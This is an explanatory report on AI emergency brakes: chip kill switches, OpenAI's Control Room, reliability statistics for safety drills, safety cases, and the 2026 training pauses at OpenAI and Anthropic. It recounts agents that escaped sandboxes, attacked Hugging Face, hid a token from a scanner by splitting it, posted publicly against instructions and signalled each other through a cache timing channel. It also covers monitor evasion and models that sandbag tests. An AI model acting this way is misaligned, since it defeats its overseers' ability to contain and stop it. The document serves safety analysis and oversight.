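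Slowing a model helps only if someone uses the extra time. On 11 July, OpenAI's agents needed about 11.5 hours to get from confidential data to running their own commands at Hugging Face. A fivefold slowdown might have stretched that to as much as 57 hours, though probably less, because agents also wait for websites and other programs. At that upper limit, an alert within the first hour would have given staff more than two days to respond. But OpenAI's alert came after eight days, and by then even a slowed attack could have succeeded.

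### What exists and how long replacement would take

Ansari rates each mechanism by how close it is to use. "Requires R&D" means the mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The Princeton paper appeared three months after the survey, so Ansari did not rate memory throttles.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a cloud customer | Currently deployable | Cloud companies already do it |
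| Limiting the size of chip clusters from outside the chip | Near-term | The basic technology, though it needs more engineering |
| Off switch in the chip | Requires R&D | A detailed circuit design |
| Licence enforced by the chip | Requires R&D | Some parts, such as signed firmware and usage counters |
| Communication limit in the chip | Speculative | Proposals |
| Memory throttle | Not rated | Circuit designs and a simulation |

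None of the four kinds of chip brake has a publicly documented prototype that could resist a determined attacker. The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which lets customers unlock extra features on chips they have already bought. The H100's security features are useful building blocks, but Nvidia designed them to protect cloud customers from one another, and they do not protect the chip from an owner with laboratory equipment.

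How strong the protection must be depends on the attacker. Ansari thinks existing techniques could, in principle, stop a company that wants to avoid licence costs. A government laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but repeating the work on thousands would be too expensive. Ansari therefore argues that it is enough for tampering to cost more than obeying the rules or to leave marks that inspectors can find. This is more realistic than making chips impossible to alter, but it requires someone to inspect them.

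*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that leading firms could develop sufficiently secure chips in 18 months to four years. Ansari gives the same range and adds another four years for the chips to become widespread. If the firms began in late 2026, that would happen sometime between 2032 and 2034.

Rapid growth in the number of chips would help only partly. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year, and every new chip has an off switch. Even if nobody retires an old chip, the share of computing power without a switch falls to half after one year and about 6% after four. But the old chips would still have as much computing power as the whole world has today, enough to train and run today's frontier models, and better methods would let their owners do more with them each year. A firmware licence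 could cover some of these chips much sooner if their owners installed it, but the protection would be weaker.

The plan also relies on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips. Ansari warns that this may change before the new hardware is ready, particularly as China builds its own industry. A manufacturer outside the scheme could sell chips with no switch, and some customers would pay extra for them.

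### A switch that someone else controls

Nvidia opposes building kill switches and back doors into chips. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, the Cyberspace Administration of China demanded documents about an alleged back door in the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., responded in August 2025 with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that kill switches and back doors would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and create single points of failure. He compared installing a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake.

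Reber cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993 and that gave officials a way to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users distrusted it. Reber also pointed out that Nvidia's products run in medical scanners and air-traffic systems, where an unexpected shutdown could kill people.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to say this, since foreign customers may avoid a chip that the US government could switch off. The Chinese demand shows that even a suspected switch can cause trouble for the company. But the security argument still needs an answer.

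CNAS replies that operating licences need neither secret monitoring nor a hidden way into the chip. The owner would know about the licence, and the authority would not see the owner's data. CNAS also wants to use the licences mainly on AI chips in data centres, so most medical scanners would be unaffected. This largely answers the comparison with the Clipper Chip, but an attacker, or the authority itself, could still stop a very large number of chips at once.

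How an attacker could shut down chips depends on the design. If the switch responds to "off" commands, someone who steals its key can turn off every chip that accepts that key. In Petrie's design, chips need new approvals to keep running, so a thief can only use the key to keep them on. To shut the chips down, an attacker has to prevent new approvals from arriving, for example by destroying the keys or cutting off the network. Petrie therefore proposes backup copies of the keys in several places, approvals that last for days, and plans to deliver them by satellite or on physical storage devices if the network fails. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from a theft.

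Sharing the power to approve licences also helps, though requiring more signatures to prevent forgery makes the chips easier to stop. Suppose there are nine regulators and any six can approve a licence. A thief needs six keys to forge a licence, while an attacker must disable four regulators to stop the chips. If all nine had to sign, forgery would be harder, but disabling one regulator would stop every chip. Under the six-of-nine rule, any four governments could also stop the chips by refusing to sign.

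Many countries would object to giving foreign governments that power over their hospitals, banks and laboratories, and better circuits would not change that. Ansari regards this objection as the main obstacle to remote shutdown and notes that nobody has worked out a detailed way to share the authority. In a mistaken or malicious shutdown, a chip that slows down when its licence expires would do less damage than one that stops, but a slowdown to 1% of normal speed would be almost as harmful to anyone who relied on the chip.

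## Testing whether a brake will work

A fault in an emergency brake can go unnoticed until an emergency, because nobody uses the brake at other times. On 20 September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs found a gap in the company's block on internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the relevant request, and that a reviewer acknowledged it roughly three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours, until staff stopped it by hand. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and that when it didn't, there was confusion about whether it should have stopped at all.

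Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’* describes a letter to Congress on 2 September in which OpenAI presented fully automatic shutdown as a goal. OpenAI also has a rule that staff must dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes or pause the activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) had reported in August that this rule already covered training runs in which OpenAI's most capable models use tools. If the alert counted as severe, staff took about five times as long as the rule allows. The monitoring and the manual stop both worked, but the staff response to the alert, which connects them, failed.

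### Verification and validation

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service for stopping jobs on its research systems. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that Control Room gives every research job an identification number. Before a model produces any output for a job, the software that runs the model checks the number with Control Room. Once a person or a monitoring system orders the job to stop, the software refuses the job's requests. The refusals can take up to 35 seconds to begin, because the software stores recent approvals to cope with the volume of requests. At the pace of the July attack on Hugging Face, agents could take one or two more actions in that time.

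Engineers distinguish between verifying a brake and validating it. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities that grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants, defines verification as showing that a system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?"). It defines validation as ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs ("did I build the right system?").

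Suppose OpenAI tests Control Room every week by stopping a randomly chosen job, and the model's output always ends within 35 seconds. These drills verify that the switch works. But in an emergency like the one in July, when agents left a script running on Hugging Face's servers, the script would keep running even if Control Room cut the agents off from the model on time. CIOL notes that even on OpenAI's own machines, the underlying research process may continue after it loses access to the model.

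The specification in this example is about model output, but the emergency involves a program that can now run without it. Further drills can't reveal the mistake because the switch will pass all of them. To validate the switch, staff have to list possible emergencies, such as a stolen copy of the weights or an agent that has rented computers elsewhere, and work out which ones the switch would end. They need another brake for the rest. OpenAI describes Control Room as only one part of its protections, and it has separate means of taking models offline for customers.

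### How often a seldom-used brake fails

Engineers rate safety devices that people seldom use by their average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the device won't work when someone needs it. Many faults stay hidden until a test, so the result depends on how often faults arise and how long they remain:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

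The formula divides by two because a fault can arise at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. Suppose a brake develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average, a rate of 0.1 a year. With yearly tests, the probability of failure is 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2, or 5%. With monthly tests, it is 0.1 × 1/12 ÷ 2, or about 0.4%. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, the first figure would fall in the lowest grade of reliability and the second in the next grade up.

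Only hidden faults count in the formula, so designers can improve the result by making faults obvious. Control Room is fail-closed, so if it breaks down, models produce no output for research jobs until it is working again. Hundreds of researchers would report that fault within minutes. The dangerous faults are those where Control Room keeps running but approves a job that somebody has stopped, or where some software bypasses it. OpenAI continuously checks for such software, though CIOL points out that OpenAI has published no independent assessment showing that it has closed every bypass.

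The formula is also accurate only if a test finds every fault. Suppose monthly drills find only 80% of them, and the rest remain until the company rebuilds the system after five years. The faults that drills find contribute about 0.3% to the probability of failure. The others contribute 0.02 × 5 ÷ 2, or 5%. Monthly drills that miss a fifth of the faults therefore leave the brake slightly less reliable than yearly tests that miss none. Once drills are reasonably frequent, a company gains more by making them realistic than by holding them more often.

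### How many successful drills are enough

The failure rate of 0.1 a year was an assumption. Nobody knows the rate for a new kind of brake, so a company has to estimate reliability from its own tests. If n independent tests all succeed, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n.

The number of tests needed depends on how likely an unreliable brake is to pass them all by chance. If a brake fails with probability p on each use, the chance that it succeeds n times in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−pn</sup> when p is small. That chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that a brake fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a company therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, it needs about 4,700 tests in total, with no other failures. In practice, engineers would repair the fault,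 and the earlier tests would then have been done on a different version of the brake.

A company that holds one drill a month would need 250 years to complete 3,000. Even if all 12 drills in the first year succeeded, the brake could still have a failure rate above 20%.

Automation can test part of a brake. A company could start a small job, order it to stop and check the result thousands of times a day. It could not test nearly as often how an engineer who gets an alert at three in the morning decides whether to believe it. After a year of thousands of automated tests and 12 staff drills, the company would know a great deal about its software but very little about how well the whole brake works. OpenAI's problem in September was in the staff response, which is hard to test in bulk.

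A proof can sometimes replace tests of a brake's software. Song and colleagues describe formal verification, which gives a complete guarantee that a system meets its specification under stated assumptions. They say current methods can't provide strong assurances about how frontier models behave. But ordinary software can enforce the rule that a stopped job gets no more output, and engineers may be able to prove that a program does this. The proof would still depend on its assumptions, such as that every request passes through that program.

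### Why AI makes these figures less reliable

The rule of three requires independent tests, and drills are usually too alike to count as independent. Suppose a brake always works in some situations and always fails in others, as software often does. If a company drills 100 randomly chosen situations 30 times each, it has 3,000 results but only 100 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3%, not 0.1%. Drills that all use the same test job, at the same time of day, with the same engineer on duty, may provide little more evidence than a single test.

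AI systems also change quickly, whereas a lift brake stays much the same over a year, apart from wear. Suppose engineers change the software around a model 50 times a year, and each change has a 1% chance of breaking the brake without anyone noticing. That would cause a hidden fault every two years on average, and with monthly drills the brake would be broken about 2% of the time. Testing the brake after each change, before the new software goes into use, would be safer. OpenAI's choice of where to put Control Room also helps here. Raj reports that the company's research jobs run on code that many teams frequently rewrite, but requests for model output pass through a small number of uniform programs. A new model can still invalidate earlier test results, because a brake that stopped its predecessor may not stop a model that is better at hacking.

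A capable model may also behave differently if it recognises a drill. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists a study of gaps between agents' behaviour in safety tests and in ordinary use. Such differences matter most for brakes that rely on the model to stop when asked. Control Room doesn't need the model's cooperation, but a model trying to continue might look for software that skips the authorisation check, and it may have no reason to do so in a drill. Having agents attack the brake is therefore a better test than stopping agents that are busy with something else.

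People behave differently in drills too. Staff who know a drill will start at two o'clock have the right screen open and don't worry about ruining a colleague's experiment. In a real emergency, they may be unsure whether the alarm is genuine, whether the software has already responded, or whether they are allowed to stop an expensive run. A company can only find out how they handle that uncertainty by running unannounced drills that stop real work.

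### When two brakes fail together

A second brake can protect against failure of the first. If each fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail only 0.25% of the time. But a single fault or event can also disable both, which is called a common-cause failure.

Suppose two brakes each fail 5% of the time, and 10% of each brake's failures have a shared cause that disables both at once. The shared cause then occurs 0.5% of the time, and each brake fails for its own reasons another 4.5% of the time. Both brakes fail about 0.5% + 4.5% × 4.5%, or 0.7%, of the time, nearly three times the 0.25% for independent brakes.

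| Share of failures with a common cause | Two brakes both fail | Three brakes all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 2.5% |

A third brake helps a lot if the brakes fail independently, but hardly at all if half of the failures have a common cause. A company can't easily measure the share of failures with a common cause from its own drills, because it would first have to see the brakes fail many times.

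AI companies have several likely sources of common-cause failure. The agents in the July incident exploited weaknesses in infrastructure that many jobs shared. The monitors that can order Control Room to stop a job are AI models, so a trick that fools one may fool others trained similarly. At a company like Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, the same model may have written one brake and reviewed the other. It could overlook the same kind of mistake in both or, if it were badly misaligned, leave the same weakness in both on purpose. This overlap may grow. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

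Having a different author write each brake prevents fewer shared failures than one might hope. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. If people working separately make overlapping mistakes, a single model that writes two brakes will probably repeat even more of its mistakes in both.

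After the September incident, OpenAI added controls at two independent layers, and it says that either would have blocked the agent's route to the internet. This is a sensible repair, but the layers could still fail together if, for example, the same people wrote and reviewed both, or one stolen administrator account could switch off both. Brakes that work in different ways are less likely to share a fault. A company could combine Control Room with a separate team that can cut the network or the power, using accounts and equipment that research agents cannot access.

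### Safety cases

A company that wants to show that a brake works needs a way to combine drills, proofs and arguments about common causes. Aviation and nuclear power commonly use safety cases, according to *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In its sketches of safety cases for AI, Anthropic says that a case should ideally conclude with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, and that a full case could run to hundreds of pages.

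The main claim for a brake might be that any job that triggers a severe alert will stop within 30 minutes. The company would then have to show that the alert reaches someone, that this person decides in time, that the command works, and that nothing the job started is still running elsewhere. Each of these smaller claims needs evidence and a list of assumptions. Critics can then challenge specific assumptions, and staff can check them against what happens later.

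OpenAI did this after the September incident. It wrote that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" and that its monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The first assumption was false and the second was true, but neither covered whether the run would stop after the alert.

On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases covering reinforcement learning runs. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines don't cover the use of models by staff or customers. OpenAI recommends testing containment with models from the training runs themselves, storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and pausing runs automatically after a serious alert. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for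 aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

According to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should each be able to veto a training run. The report also recommends that managers' performance reviews take account of the safety case and how they handle incidents, and that a run pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. This last rule would not have helped in September, when a reviewer acknowledged the alert within minutes and the run carried on. A better rule would pause the run unless someone actively decides to let it continue.

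The guidelines are a clear improvement on relying on each team's judgement, but they leave the decision with people who want the run to go ahead. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would ideally also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. He wants attempts at misbehaviour to count as incidents even if a safeguard prevents them. For a brake, these attempts would be valuable evidence, since they are much more common than successes and show which defences are being tested. He doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model.

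By November, OpenAI required every research job that used agents to have an approved safety case linked to its Control Room registration. The quality of each safety case still depends on whoever approves it.

### Drills, replays and outside tests

An early version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* included "safety drills" to test how the company's culture would hold up in an emergency, according to *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. The tests OpenAI has described in detail in 2026 mostly concern detection and containment.

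In July, for example, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which a model had misbehaved while staff were using it, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. The company later replayed recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox.

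Replays are more convincing than invented examples because they use real misbehaviour, but they can't show how agents or engineers would respond to an alert. Agents that lost access halfway through might have tried another route, and no engineer had to decide whether to halt an expensive experiment. The September incident tested similar monitoring live. The alert came quickly, as the replay would suggest, but the stop took hours.

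Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI has since made such tests continuous. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that in these tests its strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Having models attack the barriers addresses the problem of drills in which the model has no reason to resist. But it works only if the models do their best, because one that deliberately held back could make a weak barrier look strong.

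In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found further weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. A brake that depends on monitoring could not have stopped those actions. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its current safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

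Song and colleagues describe verifying that emergency response mechanisms will withstand human error and exploitation by increasingly capable AI systems as a significant challenge and an open research problem. They also ask how responders can isolate the affected parts of a system while keeping critical functions running. A drill that switches off an unimportant research job is a poor test of this, because nobody depends on the job.

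### What to ask a company that claims to have an off switch

OpenAI's 35-second figure is measured from when Control Room receives the command, so it excludes the time staff take to send it. In September, even an instant switch would have made almost no difference if staff had still taken two and a half hours to use it. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results, the number of jobs it has stopped with Control Room, or how many of those stops followed false alarms.

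A reader could reasonably ask such a company for:

- The specification, including what counts as stopped, which models and computers the switch covers, and which emergencies it does not address.
- A record of every drill and every real use, failures included, with the time from the first alert to confirmation that nothing was still running. The record should identify drills that staff knew about beforehand, and the software and model in use at the time.
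- Results from drills in which agents tried to defeat the switch, and from drills that interrupted work people cared about.
- A list of what the company's brakes have in common, such as administrator accounts, network equipment, and the people or AI models that wrote and reviewed the code.
- Reports from outsiders who chose the moment, gave the command themselves and tested again after any repairs. Evaluators who work inside the company could do this without much notice.

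Some of this would have to stay confidential, since details of how a switch works could help someone disable it. The company could show those details to outside testers and publish the number of drills, the failures and the times.

The drills need not be very expensive. If a training run uses 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, and engineers save a checkpoint first, a 15-minute stop costs about $5,000, and 60 stops cost about $300,000. If all 60 succeeded, and they were varied enough to count as independent, the company could claim that its brake fails less than 5% of the time in conditions like those of the drills. Outsiders could check this claim, though it still allows a high failure rate for a device meant to prevent a catastrophe.

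## Pauses by single companies in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of their own work in 2026 without a government order or an agreement with rivals. In every case below, the company decided when to stop and whether and when to resume. The table leaves out the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 because US export controls caused it.

| What stopped | What came before | What continued | How long | What allowed a restart |
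|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: staff access to a long-running model | Unwanted actions during internal use | Training and testing of the model | Not published | New tests, more training and a monitor that can pause a session |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Attack on Hugging Face | Other research and customer products | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
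| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same attack, and signs of Astra's hacking ability | Smaller runs and tests | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI: training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An agent's escape on 20 September | Customer products | 11 days | Repairs, and attacks on the defences by OpenAI's own agents |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | Sale of GPT-6 Astra | Still held back on 18 November | No restart yet |
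| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Breaches of three organisations during tests | Lower-risk training | Several weeks for the environments | Anthropic's own judgement |

### A model that OpenAI took back from its staff

The first of these pauses began before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had given some staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and then withdrew it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) explains why.

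In one internal test, the model found a better way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the result on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. In another case, a scanner detected an access token, a kind of digital key, and blocked the model. The model split the token in two so the scanner wouldn't recognise it, then rejoined the halves when it needed the token.

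OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless by itself. It then restored limited access. In the 20 July post, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

On the same day, responders at OpenAI found the Hugging Face credentials that linked its agents to the attack. The new safeguards covered staff use of the model, whereas the attack came from a test. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had not been monitoring every test and training run in which models used tools. The pause had fixed the problem only where staff had noticed it, leaving other parts of the company exposed.

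### The pauses after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's response to the attack was much broader. On 20 July it shut down the service that supplied isolated computing environments for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI soon reopened a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item to decide what could safely resume.

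In the best-known part of this response, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates the halt to late July. OpenAI announced it on 18 August, and stressed in *Pacing our model development* that it had not paused all research or all training, and had not paused any customer products.

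OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Meanwhile, staff used smaller runs to check the safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour. OpenAI wanted its networks arranged so that a single break-in would not be enough to reach the internet. It also required monitoring of every reinforcement learning run and test in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. When OpenAI announced the restart on 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

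On 7 August, OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new security rules. It did so because of Astra's hacking ability, although Astra had nothing to do with the attack. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. That order is sensible because stopping safety research delays the work needed to end the pause.

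Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the new protocols as an attempt to avoid losing control of models during training. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*, told reporters that everything the company was doing was meant to prevent a repeat. A smaller escape followed about a month later.

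### The September pause and its end

On 20 September, the agent got out through a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and contacted a public chatbot. After staff stopped the run by hand, OpenAI paused much more than that run.

OpenAI's announcements differ slightly on how much it paused. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the pause covered training, evaluations and running the most capable models with tools. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for recursive self-improvement, wrote on X that "all inference" for those models had stopped. OpenAI later referred to restarting "internal inference", so the pause apparently did not affect customers.

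OpenAI would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing further red-teaming, which means attacking its own defences to find weaknesses. For the model that escaped, OpenAI decided to abandon the training run and start a new one with improvements to alignment. This probably lost more training progress than any other option would have, but better network controls would not have removed any bad habits the model had already learned.

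OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began by the count in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It described the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. OpenAI had left a few connections open for services such as logging and authentication. During the red-teaming, its agents found flaws "in almost every one of these services" that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Agents that were supposed to be isolated also found a way to communicate by changing what was in a processor's cache and timing how long data took to load.

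OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and added checks for agents that try to collaborate. It says that the exercise found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Harder routes may still exist, and the agents had just found flaws that nobody knew about. The result is therefore a better reason to restart under close monitoring than to trust the barriers.

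OpenAI kept one restriction after the pause ended. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has them practise on an "offline world" of stored web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company will keep this rule until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not said what those safeguards would be. Unlike the pause, which had written conditions for ending it, the internet ban has none that an outsider could check.

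There may have been more than one escape. Transluce, an independent AI research organisation, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to Kahn's questions about this when his article appeared.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the pauses at Anthropic

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 18 November, OpenAI still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

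This decision is the clearest case of a company giving up a product launch because of how a model behaved in tests. It doesn't show that development slowed, since OpenAI could have kept using the model or training its successor.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, the company reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A training environment is the set of tasks and tools with which a model practises. One that teaches a model to exploit software flaws, for example, can do more damage if it leaks than one that teaches arithmetic. Pausing only the riskier environments lets other training continue, but it relies on the company to classify them correctly.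 OpenAI's agent escaped in September while working on a task that involved searching for information, which sounds much less dangerous than hacking.

### What the companies were willing to stop

Both companies could stop large parts of their research within days, and OpenAI shut down its training service on the day it linked its agents to the attack. This answers a common doubt about whether a company with many teams and expensive chips can halt at all. The companies were slower to decide that a warning justified a halt.

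The pauses were also partial. OpenAI stopped certain kinds of training for certain models and kept selling its products. The delays to Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra postponed some revenue, but neither company withdrew a product that customers already depended on. The 2026 cases therefore give little evidence of how a company would act if a pause threatened most of its income.

Nearly all of the pauses followed an incident. The main exceptions were the GPT-6.1 Astra pause and some of the restrictions on Astra, which were prompted by test results alone. An incident gives a company strong reasons to stop, since another break-in could bring lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. A warning about a danger that hasn't yet harmed anyone creates less pressure.

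The company could make most of the fixes itself, such as repairing software, isolating machines and adding monitors. In June, Anthropic's Favaro and Clark wrote about a pause with a different purpose, which was to let institutions and alignment research catch up. That could take months or years, and the company could not end the pause by fixing its own systems.

Companies also decided internally when to restart. OpenAI wrote in its November account that its determinations about its safeguards "may be reviewed" by its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Outsiders often heard too late to object. OpenAI disclosed the withdrawal of its long-running model after restoring access, and announced the October restart about three weeks after it happened. A company may need to keep some details secret while it repairs a flaw, but it could publish its restart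 conditions and let an outside evaluator confirm that it has met them before training resumes.

### What a pause costs when rivals continue

OpenAI says its new security standards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. If two companies have the same number of chips and only one does this monitoring, the other can run about 20% more model activity.

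A pause can also shrink a company's lead. If a company stops all progress for 11 days while its nearest rival continues at the same speed as before, it loses about an eighth of a three-month lead, or most of a two-week lead. PYMNTS summed up the competitive problem in the headline of its August report, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

A short pause can still be in a company's interest, because repeated break-ins may set it back far more than two weeks. Companies have a much stronger incentive to continue when the pause has no clear end and the harm would fall mostly on other people. They have tried to address this by writing rules for themselves in advance.

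### Promises to pause and their exceptions

Most of these promises appear in frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Twelve companies published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that new laws increasingly use these documents to hold companies accountable. A company that weakens its framework can therefore also weaken what a regulator can enforce.

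Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. A 2024 revision allowed it to lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy relies instead on published safety goals and regular reports on the risks of the company's models.

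Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going, much as Favaro and Clark argued in June. Anthropic added that careful developers who stopped would be unable to do safety research on the most capable models. It also argued that a company needs government help to provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against theft by the most capable states.

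Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft of the policy, warned in the same TIME article that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The exception for close competition also lifts the commitment when companies are most tempted to cut corners, which is when they are level with one another. Anthropic would reply that this is when a pause by one company achieves the least. Both points can be true, so the policy can't be relied on to produce a pause in a close race.

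The pauses Anthropic reported in August came six months after it dropped the pledge, so a company can pause for a few weeks without having formally promised to. They are weak evidence about longer pauses, because Anthropic was responding to breaches by its own models and could restart within weeks.

OpenAI promises to respond to unacceptable risks, "including by slowing or stopping" the development or deployment of systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. It cites the summer's reinforcement learning pause as an example of keeping that promise. But its *Preparedness Framework* also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements for a type of risk if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a model at the High or Critical level for that risk without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and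 its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI justifies the exception by arguing that its own precautions can achieve less when a dangerous model is already on the market. Blocking criminals on ChatGPT protects fewer people if they can get the same help from a rival's model. The conditions make the exception harder to abuse, particularly the requirement to announce any change, which would give critics a chance to object.

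But OpenAI would judge for itself whether the added risk was meaningful. If five companies each increased the risk by a tenth and each considered that too small to matter, together they would increase it by half. The requirement to remain safer than the rival also sets only a relative limit, which depends on the least careful company in the market. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attempts to misuse a model and a rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could lower its own to 50% and still meet that condition. If another company then released an equally dangerous model with safeguards that stopped only 10%, OpenAI could go lower still. The other two conditions might prevent these reductions.

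## Agreements among companies to pause or slow down

Two companies can both want a slowdown and still race each other. Suppose each decides every month whether to pause or continue. The invented numbers below show what a month is worth to each company, counting both profit and safety.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 for each | 0 for the company, 4 for the rival |
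| Company continues | 4 for the company, 0 for the rival | 1 for each |

If the rival pauses, the company gets 4 for continuing and 3 for pausing. If the rival continues, the company gets 1 for continuing and nothing for pausing. The company does better by continuing in both cases, and so does its rival, so both continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. According to 80,000 Hours, every week that a company pauses alone, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers.

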